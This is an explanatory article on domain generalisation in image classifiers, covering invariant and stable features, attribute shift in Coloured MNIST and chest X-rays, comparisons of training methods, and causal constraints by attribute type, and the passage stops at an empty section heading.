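# Invariant and domain-specific features in neural networks: learning them, testing them under attribute shift, and reading heatmaps of them

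## Domains, attributes and the features a network can learn

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Most are now neural networks. Developers collect pictures whose correct class (the label) they know, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The developers then measure the network's accuracy on labelled pictures kept out of training and use that figure to predict its accuracy on new pictures.

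The forecast is sound if the new pictures come from the same distribution as the old ones. But people often move a model to a hospital with different scanners and patients, or to a camera in another forest, and its accuracy can fall a long way. Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train a model on several sources of data so that it works on a source not used in training. Its accuracy there depends largely on which properties of the input the network learns, and on whether those properties go with the same labels in the new source.

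A *domain* is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera site or a drawing style. An *attribute* is a property of an example other than its label, such as colour, viewpoint, background or scanner. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a network that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. The network's performance varied between clinics. Each clinic is a domain, and room lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops are attributes that change the photograph but not the disease.

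*Attribute shift* is a change between training and test data in how often attribute values occur or how they correlate with the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well by classifying the landscape, but it may then misclassify a cow on a beach. The link between green and "cow" is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

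### Representation, last layer and ordinary training

A network of this kind has two parts. The first, usually many layers deep, turns the picture x into a list of numbers z = g(x), the *representation*. The second, the *last layer*, is a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies every number by a weight and adds the products to get a score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the list has 128 numbers for a small network on coloured digits and 2,048 for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on PACS (9,991 pictures of objects in different styles). A *feature* is one of these numbers, or a combination of them, that tracks some property of the picture, such as how round an outline is or how green the lower half is. Developers do not choose the features, which result from training.

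*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both parts to make the average loss on the pooled training data as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. For K domains of equal size, and in the notation of *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), with f for the last layer, the quantity is

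(1/K) × the sum over domains k of the average of loss(f(g(x)), y) in domain k.

Because the formula only adds the domains up, a feature that helps a great deal in one domain and slightly in another can count for as much as one that helps equally in both. The sum therefore loses information about how the domains differ. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often discard this information even earlier. MNIST's creators, for example, shuffled the writers in this well-known collection of handwritten digits so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes, which removed the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

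### Two meanings of "invariant"

The usual advice is to prefer invariant features, but "invariant" can refer to different properties, and these can conflict. One is a lack of response to an attribute, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input one would have seen had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if its output is the same whichever value Z takes, that is, if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except on a set of cases with probability zero. This definition does not involve labels or domains. For example, a sentiment classifier that is invariant to cuisine gives a restaurant review the same score after someone replaces "Mexican" with "Indian". Similarly, a single feature is an *attribute-invariant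 feature* if its value stays the same when a named attribute changes and the rest of the input does not.

The other property, which Arjovsky and colleagues require, is that each value of the representation that occurs in the domains being compared has the same expected label in all of them. For common loss functions, this is equivalent to the same last layer being optimal in every domain. A feature with this property is a *stable feature*. Stability describes populations, so it doesn't determine how the feature's value would change if someone recolored a single image.

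A sign of disease can look the same in every domain and still have a different relation to the label in each. Suppose that a white patch in the lung shows up in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, and that it looks identical on every scanner. (These two rates are invented.) *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a pneumonia label on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Among 10,000 Mount Sinai images, the patch would appear in 2,736 with pneumonia and 658 without, so a patch would mean pneumonia 81% of the time. Among 10,000 NIH images, it would appear in 96 with pneumonia and 988 without, and would mean pneumonia 9% of the time. A last layer that fits one hospital would therefore give wrong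 answers in the other.

The remedy in this case is to keep the feature and correct the probability. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that when only the disease rate differs, the distribution of images given the disease stays the same, so Bayes' rule with the new rate gives the right probability. The patch multiplies the odds of pneumonia by eight in both hospitals, and only the starting odds differ. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends the same kind of adjustment. A change of scanner is different because it changes the images themselves.

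The pattern is similar but less clear in real data. Zech and colleagues trained a network on NIH images and set its threshold separately at each hospital to detect 95% of pneumonia cases. The network correctly classified a similar share of the other images as negative at both hospitals, 24.7% at NIH and 21.2% at Mount Sinai. But 1.5% of its positive predictions were correct at NIH, compared with 40.1% at Mount Sinai. Part of that gap may come from the labels, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive.

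A feature can also be stable across hospitals and still depend on which scanner took the image. Patients too ill to travel to the radiology department get their X-rays from a portable scanner, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to treat traces of that scanner as evidence of pneumonia. If every hospital used portable scanners in the same way, this feature would be stable, and a model built on it would stay accurate in new hospitals. But the model would change its answer when the same patient moved from one machine to the other, which makes it a poor guide to what is in the lungs.

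A third common requirement is that features have the same distribution in every domain, whatever the label. Arjovsky and colleagues show how this can fail, using two domains that differ only in their share of positives, 50% in one and 90% in the other. If the feature distributions are equal, the classifier must call the same share of examples positive in both domains. A classifier that is perfect in the first domain therefore calls half the examples positive in the second, where its accuracy can be at most 60%. (The paper gives a ceiling of 20%, which appears to be a slip.) Ordinary training on the first domain alone would have produced a classifier that works in both. Wang and Veitch identify five notions of invariance behind existing training methods, observe that they often contradict one another, and conclude that the right choice depends on what causes what in the data.

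Ignoring an attribute does help in a new domain under some conditions. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the causal relations stay the same and only the non-causal link between attribute and label changes, then among predictors that ignore the attribute, the one that is best on the training data is also best in the new domain. The proof needs extra assumptions where the input causes the label. It also excludes any change in how common each label is, so it doesn't cover the pneumonia example. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two ideas separate in a similar way. It uses pairs of pictures, such as the same bird against two backgrounds, to find which directions in the representation respond to the background. The pairs cannot establish that the remaining directions have a fixed relation to the label, which is a separate assumption.

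Both properties are hard to confirm from labelled data. If a predictor ignores an attribute, certain statistical independences follow. For instance, when the label is a cause of the input, the output must be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. But Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, shows that these independences can hold even when the predictor responds to the attribute, and that they do not limit how strongly it responds.

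A feature is stable only relative to a list of domains. In the cow example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, and this difference reveals that the background is not stable. If the figure had been 90% in both countries and the backgrounds had otherwise been alike, "green" would have passed as stable. A longer list makes such accidents rarer, but *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* argues that each added domain also shrinks the set of features that qualify, and that the lost features may be useful ones that only some of the domains share.

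A feature is *domain-specific* if its distribution among examples with the same label differs between domains. The background in the cow photographs is one example. A feature can fail the test of stability without being domain-specific, as the white patch in the lung does.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST, a small dataset that researchers still use, to test invariant risk minimisation, their method for finding stable features. The dataset is simple enough that all of this can be worked out with arithmetic. It starts from the 70,000 grey digits of MNIST. Each picture gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. Flipping this label at random with probability 25% gives the final label. Each digit is then coloured red or green according to its final label, but a second random draw swaps the colour with a probability that depends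 on the domain: 10% and 20% in the two training domains, and 90% in the test domain.

The order of the steps matters because shape determines only the provisional label, while colour depends on the final label. A classifier that uses only shape can therefore match the final label at most 75% of the time.

| Agreement with the label | Training domain A | Training domain B | Pooled training data | Test domain |
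|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

In the pooled data, with the two domains in equal parts, colour indicates the correct label 85% of the time, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1. The odds for shape are 3 to 1. The two cues err independently, so a predictor that uses both can multiply the odds. When shape and colour indicate the same label, the odds in its favour are 17 to 1. When they conflict, the odds are 5.7 to 3, or 1.9 to 1, in favour of the label indicated by colour. The most accurate predictor on the pooled data therefore gives the same answers as one that uses only colour. It is right on 85% of the training distribution and 10% of the test distribution. A predictor that uses only shape is right on 75% of both.

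| Case | Share of training data | Colour right | Share of test data | Colour right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 67.5% | 94% | 30% | 25% |
| Shape and colour conflict | 32.5% | 65% | 70% | 4% |

Shape does affect the predictor's confidence. On test pictures where colour and shape indicate the same label, a predictor fitted to the pooled data assigns that label a probability of 94% but is right only a quarter of the time. Training on domain B alone, where colour is weakest, would not have helped, because colour matches the label there with odds of 4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for shape. The predictor would follow shape over colour only if colour matched the label less than 75% of the time in training.

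Trained networks come close to these figures. Over ten runs of ordinary training, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. A training score above 85% means that the network also fitted some of the random flips in its training pictures, and a test score above 10% suggests that it classified a few pictures by shape. The same procedure on grey versions of the pictures, which have no colour to use, gave 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain.

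Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training domains. It would also do so in the test domain for someone who knew of the reversal, because reading colour backwards there is right 90% of the time. Shape's advantage is that it is 75% accurate in every domain, though this is ten points below colour on the training distribution. Bai and colleagues note more generally that unstable features can carry real information about the label in the training domains, so removing them may lower accuracy there.

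Coloured MNIST is also a simpler case than the hospitals. A digit's shape does not change when its colour does, and shape has the same relation to the label in all three domains, so shape is the invariant feature in both senses of the word. Success on this dataset therefore cannot show which kind of invariance a method has found. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching feature distributions within each label could in principle solve the task as well as their method does, because the mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in every domain.

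### Learned, used, and still valid elsewhere

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows that a network follows a feature such as colour only under certain training conditions, and that doing so causes failure only in certain new domains. The model has two inputs, one with a fixed relation to the label and one "shortcut" whose relation varies by domain. The paper measures each relation as a correlation, which is twice the agreement rate minus one. On that scale, shape (the fixed input) scores 0.5, and colour (the shortcut) scores 0.7 in the pooled training data and −0.8 at test. If the fixed input were perfect, ordinary training (with a standard penalty on large weights) would still give the shortcut some weight, but never enough to cause a mistake. If the fixed input is noisy, the classifier switches to the shortcut as soon as the shortcut's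 average training correlation is the higher of the two, as colour's is here. The classifier's error in a new domain is then (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the shortcut's correlation in that domain, so a correlation of −0.8 gives an error of 90%. In a domain where colour still agreed with the label 85% of the time, the same classifier would do better than one that used shape.

Anyone who has trained such a network therefore has three things to find out.

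A feature can be present in a network's representation, meaning that a linear classifier could recover it, even when the network's existing last layer gives it little weight. X-rays, for example, can contain a lot of information about the hospital they came from. In the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. Most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

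*Reliance* is the degree to which a model's output changes when a feature changes and the rest stays fixed. A network's ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that a pneumonia network relies on it, so Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew training sets of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They measured AUC, the chance that the network scores a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia, where 0.5 is guessing. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals. It rose to 0.899 when the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

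On images from a new domain, a third hospital system in Indiana, the network trained on equal rates scored 0.732, almost the same as on images from the first two hospitals. The network trained on unequal rates scored 0.641. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia images, so both figures are rough. The network trained on unequal rates had scored higher than the other at the first two hospitals, so those scores gave no sign of the drop.

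## Identifying which attributes shift and how

In the X-ray experiment, the network that did worst in Indiana had trained on data in which 99% of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital. Counting the cases by hospital would have revealed this before training. The first step in training such a network is therefore to list the attributes of the data and work out how each may change between training and use.

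*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking for three kinds of shift in medical data. The patients may differ, for instance in age or in how ill they are when they arrive. The recording may differ, as when one clinic measures height and weight and another asks patients to report them, or when a software update alters a scanner's images. The meaning of the label may also change. Doctors used to diagnose sepsis from signs of inflammation, but doctors using newer criteria check for failing organs, so the label covers different patients.

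A hypothetical case in the same paper shows why the source of a change matters. A model that predicts sepsis loses accuracy at a second hospital, where the input data have a different distribution. Investigators reweight the data to correct for this, with little effect. They then notice that the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the readings.

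### A fixed image generator

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, turn a list of attributes into a formula. They treat the label as one attribute among K and write the joint distribution of attributes and images as

p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) × p(x ∣ y¹, …, yᴷ).

The first factor is how often each combination of attribute values occurs. The second is the image generator, the distribution of images for a given combination. Wiles and colleagues assume that only the first changes between training and test. For example, red hearts may become more or less common, but they look the same in both datasets.

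This assumption depends on the list of attributes being complete. If a new hospital uses a different scanner and "scanner" is not on the list, images of patients with the same listed attributes will differ between hospitals, so the generator has changed. If the scanner is added to the list, the generator stays the same and the shift is a scanner value that the training data lacked.

Wiles and colleagues define three shifts and illustrate them with dSprites, a set of artificial pictures of hearts, ellipses and squares in red, green or blue, labelled by shape. In their test data, every combination of shape and colour is equally common.

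| Shift | Condition in the example | What the network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | p_train(red ∣ heart) > p_train(red), but the two are equal at test | A shape feature that outweighs colour, although colour also predicts the label in training |
| Low-data drift | p_train(red) is far below p_test(red) | A shape feature that works on red pictures after few examples of them |
| Unseen data shift | p_train(red) = 0 and p_test(red) > 0, with at least two other colours in training | A shape feature that keeps its value in a colour the network has never met |

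If the correlation were perfect, with every heart red and every red shape a heart, the training data would not show whether the label referred to shape or colour. Wiles and colleagues therefore always include at least one picture drawn without the correlation. The condition on unseen values has a similar purpose, since a network needs to see at least two colours in training to learn that colour can vary while the label stays the same.

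In Coloured MNIST, colour is spuriously correlated with the label, and the correlation reverses in the test domain. This makes the test harsher than one in which colour and label are unrelated, where a classifier that used only colour would score 50% instead of 10%.

A developer who knows the test distribution can resample the training data, giving each combination of attribute values the weight p_test/p_train. If red hearts make up 2% of the training pictures and 11% of the test pictures, each red heart in the training data gets a weight of 5.5. This can help with correlations and rare values, but not with unseen values, since there are no examples to reweight.

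### Imbalanced attributes and classes

The frequency of the label is a separate source of trouble, as the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH illustrate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give it its own place. They divide a picture x into core features x_core, which carry the label, and attributes a, and use Bayes' rule to write

P(y ∣ x) = [P(x_core ∣ y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a ∣ y, x_core) / P(a ∣ x_core)] × P(y).

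The middle factor compares how common the attribute is for this label with how common it is across all labels, among pictures with the same core features. A spurious correlation makes this factor large. The last factor is how common the label is. Under *class imbalance*, some labels are much more common than others in training but not at test. Yang and colleagues also define *attribute imbalance*, which corresponds to low-data drift, and *attribute generalisation*, which corresponds to unseen values.

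Yang and colleagues write that attribute imbalance lowers the model's confidence on rare attribute values, but the formula alone does not imply this. If an attribute is unrelated to the label, the middle factor is 1 for both rare and common values, so the best possible classifier has no bias against the rare ones. The harm would then come from having too few examples of the rare values to learn from.

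Their experiments are consistent with that reading. Retraining only the classifier on balanced data raised accuracy in the worst group (the combination of label and attribute with the lowest accuracy) by 8.1 points on datasets with mainly spurious correlation and by 11.9 points with class imbalance, but did not change it with attribute imbalance. Balancing the data used to learn the representation raised it by 1.1 points with attribute imbalance. Neither change helped with unseen attribute values.

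If the dataset records its attributes, simple statistics can reveal some of these problems. Yang and colleagues measure the link between attribute A and label Y with normalised mutual information, 2I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The score runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. To measure imbalance, they divide the entropy by its largest possible value, so 1 means all values are equally common.

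A network may use an attribute even when the score for its link to the label is low. In the X-ray data with pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, the score for hospital is only about 0.07, compared with about 0.39 for colour in the pooled training data of Coloured MNIST, although the network evidently used the hospital. Pneumonia is rare in the X-ray data, so there is little uncertainty about the label that knowing the hospital could remove. The score also ignores the direction of the link. It is higher in the Coloured MNIST test domain (0.53) than in training because the reversed link is stronger. A table of label rates for each attribute value shows both how rare the label is and the direction of the link.

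Most datasets have several shifts at once. Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images. The largest of its four combinations of bird and background has 73% of the images, and the smallest has 56 images. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

### Which methods help with which shift

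Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on their three shifts, training more than 85,000 models. Four of their six datasets show simple objects, such as toys photographed from different angles. The other two are Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals) and iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras). In each dataset they chose one attribute as the label and another to shift. In Camelyon17, the label was the presence of a tumour and the shifting attribute was the hospital. To create a spurious correlation, they arranged the data so that either all or none of a hospital's images showed tumours, then added a small number of images without this link. They ran every setting with five random seeds.

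Learned augmentation worked best on average under spurious correlation. It uses a second network to redraw each training picture with a different attribute value, such as turning a red heart blue. Pretraining, or starting from a network already trained on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs), worked best under low-data drift. It also did well with unseen values, as did standard random alterations of training pictures.

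These averages hide large differences between datasets. Pretraining was the best method for unseen values on the synthetic datasets but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Random colour changes were essential on two of the object datasets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. Methods designed for domain generalisation sometimes helped but were rarely much better than simple augmentation. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict from the dataset alone which method will work best.

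They also swapped label and attribute. In the original dSprites task, networks had to recognise shapes in an unseen colour, and some methods did better than others. When the task was to name the colour of an unseen shape, every method scored almost 100%. Both tasks used the same image collection and the same type of shift, so the type of shift alone does not determine how hard a task is. The results probably differed because colour is easy to detect whatever the shape, while a network can easily mix colour into its feature for shape. When listing attributes, it therefore helps to note which ones are easier to detect than the label.

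Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Existing methods improved on ordinary training under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly at all under attribute imbalance, and they did worse than ordinary training on unseen attribute values. These results look more pessimistic than those of Wiles and colleagues, but Yang and colleagues pretrained their image networks on ImageNet by default, so their baseline already included one of the improvements that Wiles and colleagues found most useful. Pretraining on larger datasets raised worst-group accuracy further.

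Both studies mostly assign each experiment to one kind of shift. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds. In one setting, the background colour goes with the shape while some object colours are missing from training. The study compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets from eight datasets, and trained over 100,000 models. Combinations were usually harder than single shifts, but spurious correlation alone was harder than low-data drift and unseen values together, and adding either of those to it lowered accuracy very little. This ranking comes mainly from dSprites and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, because the other datasets were too small for a fair comparison. It also reflects a severe correlation, with exceptions making up only 1% of the training data.

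Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, while Wiles and colleagues found that the best method changes from case to case. Both can be true because the same methods can beat the baseline across shifts even if their ranking changes.

The two studies agree that augmentation and pretraining are good places to start, though the evidence on real data is weaker than Jeon and colleagues' summary suggests. Without pretraining, four augmentation methods averaged 69.8% accuracy on their five controlled datasets, compared with 62.4% for a plain ResNet18, a small standard image network. On their three real datasets, the same methods averaged 51.2%, below the plain network's 53.9%. Augmentation did better on the real data only when combined with pretraining, by 68.3% to 61.6%.

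### Why an attribute goes with the label

Counts of attribute values don't show why an attribute is associated with the label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that this reason matters for choosing a training method. They assume that each input contains causal features X_c, which determine the label Y up to some noise, and that the relation between X_c and Y is the same in every domain, which makes X_c a stable feature. The other attributes A affect the input but do not cause the label.

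An attribute is *independent* if it is unrelated to the label, although its values may change between domains. One example is the angle of a digit in Rotated MNIST. Kaur and colleagues also classify the hospital in Camelyon17 as independent, because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently whether or not it contains a tumour.

A *causal* attribute, in their terms, is an effect of the label rather than a cause of it. Examples are colour in Coloured MNIST and the background in Waterbirds, which the dataset's makers chose according to the bird.

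A *confounded* attribute shares a cause with the label. Kaur and colleagues mention patients' position in medical scans, which correlated with the diagnosis because patients lying down were more likely to be ill.

An attribute is *selected* if it and the label both affect which examples enter the dataset. Suppose an archive keeps only scans that show disease or come from a new machine. All the scans it keeps from old machines then show disease, even if machine and disease are unrelated among patients.

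### The constraint for each type

Developers cannot observe X_c directly, but each type of attribute implies that X_c is statistically independent of certain other variables. Developers can therefore require the representation z to satisfy the same independences. In the table, z ⊥ A means that z has the same distribution for every value of A, and z ⊥ A ∣ Y means that this holds among examples with the same label.

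| Attribute type | Constraint in words | In symbols | If X_c also varies with the domain E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | z does not vary with the attribute, either overall or within a label | z ⊥ A and z ⊥ A ∣ Y | z ⊥ A ∣ E and z ⊥ A ∣ Y, E |
| Causal | z does not vary with the attribute among examples with the same label | z ⊥ A ∣ Y | z ⊥ A ∣ Y, E |
| Confounded | z does not vary with the attribute overall | z ⊥ A | z ⊥ A ∣ E |
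| Selected | z does not vary with the attribute among examples with the same label | z ⊥ A ∣ Y | z ⊥ A ∣ Y, E |

The last column covers cases where the causal features differ between domains, for instance because one hospital sees more women. A comparison of attribute values that mixes domains would also pick up this difference, so only comparisons within a domain are valid. For the first three types, z should also have the same distribution in every domain (z ⊥ E) when X_c does not vary with E.

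Coloured MNIST shows why the constraint for a causal attribute must be conditioned on the label. In the training data, shape and colour both agree with the label most of the time, so they are correlated with each other, and the constraint z ⊥ A would penalise the network for using shape. Among pictures with the same label, shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time whichever colour the digit has, so shape satisfies z ⊥ A ∣ Y.

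When the attribute is confounded with the label, the same condition, z ⊥ A ∣ Y, is harmful. Suppose a clinic labels a patient "high risk" if a scan shows a lesion or if the patient is over 80. It scans patients over 80 lying down and everyone else standing, so age is a common cause of position and label. Half of the patients in each age group have a lesion, so a lesion feature satisfies z ⊥ A. But among high-risk patients, everyone scanned standing has a lesion, compared with half of those scanned lying down. Enforcing z ⊥ A ∣ Y would therefore push the network away from the lesion feature, which it should use.

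### Why no single constraint suits every shift

Kaur and colleagues prove that if a predictor violates an independence constraint that X_c satisfies, the link between attribute and label can change in a way that changes the predictor's average loss, so its loss is not the same in all domains. The constraint that suits a causal attribute can be wrong for a confounded one, and vice versa, so no single constraint is valid for all four types. Any method that always applies the same constraint will therefore fail to give equal loss across domains for some dataset. Many well-known methods apply a fixed constraint, usually with the domain in place of the attribute. For example, DANN and CORAL add a term to the training loss that favours z ⊥ E.

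The conflict in the proof comes only from confounded attributes, because the constraint z ⊥ A ∣ Y, E appears in the table for every other type. It also depends on the features causing the label. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues work through the opposite case, in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes signs on an X-ray. Confounded attributes then need the condition on the label too, and z ⊥ A ∣ Y, E is valid for all four types. For diagnosis from images, a developer may therefore have less to decide if the label records the disease itself, for example from a biopsy. If the label is a doctor's reading of the image, the image causes the label and the original table applies.

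### Tests on colour and rotation

Kaur and colleagues based a training method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), on the table. The user states the type of each attribute, and the method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network violates the constraint for that type. They tested it on digits that shift in colour, in rotation or in both. In each domain, colour agreed with the label as often as in Coloured MNIST. The digits were rotated by 15 or 60 degrees in training and by 90 degrees in the test. The table of results gives accuracy in the test domain for ordinary training (ERM), invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and CACM.

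| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

The largest gain was on colour, where CACM came within five points of the 75% accuracy possible using shape. On rotation, all the methods scored about the same, which suggests that the choice of constraint matters little when the attribute has no link to the label. When both attributes shifted, CACM was the best of 16 methods but only about four points above guessing.

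Two features of the set-up favour high scores. Kaur and colleagues chose each method's settings using labelled data from the test domain, which a developer facing a new domain would not have. CACM also received the colour of every training picture, while the other methods received only the domain. The comparison on Waterbirds is fairer because the competing methods had the same information about the background as CACM. On that dataset, CACM reached 84.5% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 78.5% for DANN, the next best, and 66.0% for ordinary training.

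Kaur and colleagues tested wrong constraints on pictures of toys in which the lighting was correlated with the type of toy. The correct constraint, z ⊥ A ∣ Y, E, gave 85.4% accuracy, and dropping the condition on the domain E gave 79.7%. This gap is probably due to the domains containing different toys. On the digits, where the domains come from the same collection, the two versions differed by less than a percentage point. Dropping both the label Y and the domain gave 72.7%, still better than the 65.5% from ordinary training, so a wrong constraint can help if its penalty is mild. When they increased the weight on a penalty that ignored the label, accuracy fell below 40%, whereas accuracy with the correct constraint barely changed with the weight.

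These image experiments cover only independent and causal attributes. The evidence on the other two types comes from small artificial datasets, where the constraint with the label worked better for selected attributes and the one without it for confounded attributes, as the theory predicts.

### What the data cannot settle

Choosing a constraint requires knowing the attribute's values for the training examples, why the attribute is associated with the label, the direction of causation between features and label, and whether the causal features differ across domains. Data can supply only part of this information. A standard statistical test can show whether an attribute is associated with the label, which separates independent attributes from the other types.

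The other types can be told apart only if the dataset records every attribute, all the attributes linked to the label are of the same type, and the causal features do not vary with the domain. Kaur and colleagues show that, under these conditions, an attribute is selected if the label is independent of the domain given the attribute. If it is not, but the image is independent of the domain given the attribute and the label, the attribute is causal. Otherwise it is confounded. If the causal features may vary with the domain, different types can produce the same observed data, so identifying the type requires someone to specify how the data were generated.

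Whether and how an attribute is linked to the label depends on the dataset. According to Kaur and colleagues, the hospital in Camelyon17 has no link to the label. But Wiles and colleagues created one by selecting images so that each hospital had either only tumours or none, and the same attribute then needed a different constraint.

Unlabelled images from the new domain can help distinguish a change in disease rate from a change in the images themselves. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for this in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. It first tests whether the new images differ from a reference set, both in the model's outputs and in the features of a separate network trained without labels. If they do, it estimates the new disease rate and resamples the reference set to match. If the features no longer differ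 after resampling, the procedure attributes the shift to the disease rate. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the outputs help to show whether the disease rate has changed too.

Testing only the model's outputs would miss many changes. With 250 mammography exams, an output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on the features of trained networks detected at least 80%. In chest X-rays, output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among patients. But even the full procedure can identify only the broad kind of shift, not which attribute changed or how that attribute is linked to the label.

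Sometimes a correct account of the data yields no usable constraint on an attribute. Butler and colleagues describe photographs of skin lesions with marks that doctors drew around suspicious areas. Marking habits differ between clinics, so a network should not rely on the marks. But doctors decide where to draw by looking at the lesion, so its appearance directly influences the marks. Even among malignant lesions, the marked ones will tend to look more suspicious, and a penalty that encourages z ⊥ A ∣ Y would discourage the network from using that appearance. Butler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, editing the marks out of the training pictures. Comparing a model's predictions before and after the edit also shows whether the model relied on the marks.

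## What ordinary training learns, and refitting the last layer

Constraints like those in CACM require a developer to know which attributes shift and why they correlate with the label. Ordinary training uses only the images and their labels, but it can still produce features that don't depend on an attribute if the training data contain enough different combinations of attribute and label.

### New combinations of category and viewpoint

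Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of image network. They sorted pictures into a square grid, with a row for each object category and a column for each viewpoint. One of their datasets, Biased-Cars, contains computer-generated street scenes with five car models, viewed from five ranges of angles between front and side, so its grid has 25 cells. The networks had to name both the model and the range of angles.

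The researchers set aside one cell from every row and column for testing. Each model and each angle still appeared in training, but never in those pairs. They then built training sets that covered more and more of the remaining cells, with the same number of cells in every row and column. The number of pictures stayed constant, at 3,400 for the cars, so a training set with twice as many cells had half as many pictures per cell.

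With 10 of the 25 cells, each angle occurs with only two car models, so a network can use the angle as a clue to the model. In the test cells this clue is always wrong, because those pairs never occur in training. With 20 cells, each angle occurs with four models, so the clue is much less informative.

As the training set included more combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on new pictures of familiar combinations fell somewhat. A fall is to be expected, because the networks had to learn more varied categories from fewer examples of each combination. But a developer who tested only on familiar combinations would have preferred the least varied training set.

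Adding combinations can also bring the training angles closer to the test angles, which might have explained the gain. Madan and colleagues checked this by starting with the angles nearest to the test cells and adding more distant ones later. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports the conclusion that variety matters more than quantity. In its experiments, more pictures of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on unseen ones, while new attribute values and new combinations did. With little variety, the networks learned spurious features. With moderate variety, their features distinguished the labels but mixed the attributes in nonlinear ways. Only with high variety did the representation become *linearly factored*, which means roughly that it is a sum of one vector per attribute value:

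z(Thunderbird, side) = u(Thunderbird) + v(side).

In such a representation, three familiar combinations determine a fourth, because z(Thunderbird, side) = z(Thunderbird, front) + z(Lancer, side) − z(Lancer, front). The paper proves that, with this structure, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others. But the networks acquired this structure only after training on varied data, so the theorem does not mean that two combinations per value are enough to train a network.

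Some invariance comes from the network's design rather than the data. Madan and colleagues placed handwritten digits at nine positions in a picture and tested a network on combinations of digit and position it had not seen. Its accuracy fell to the baseline when they removed the final pooling step, which combines each feature's values from across the picture.

### Separate and shared networks

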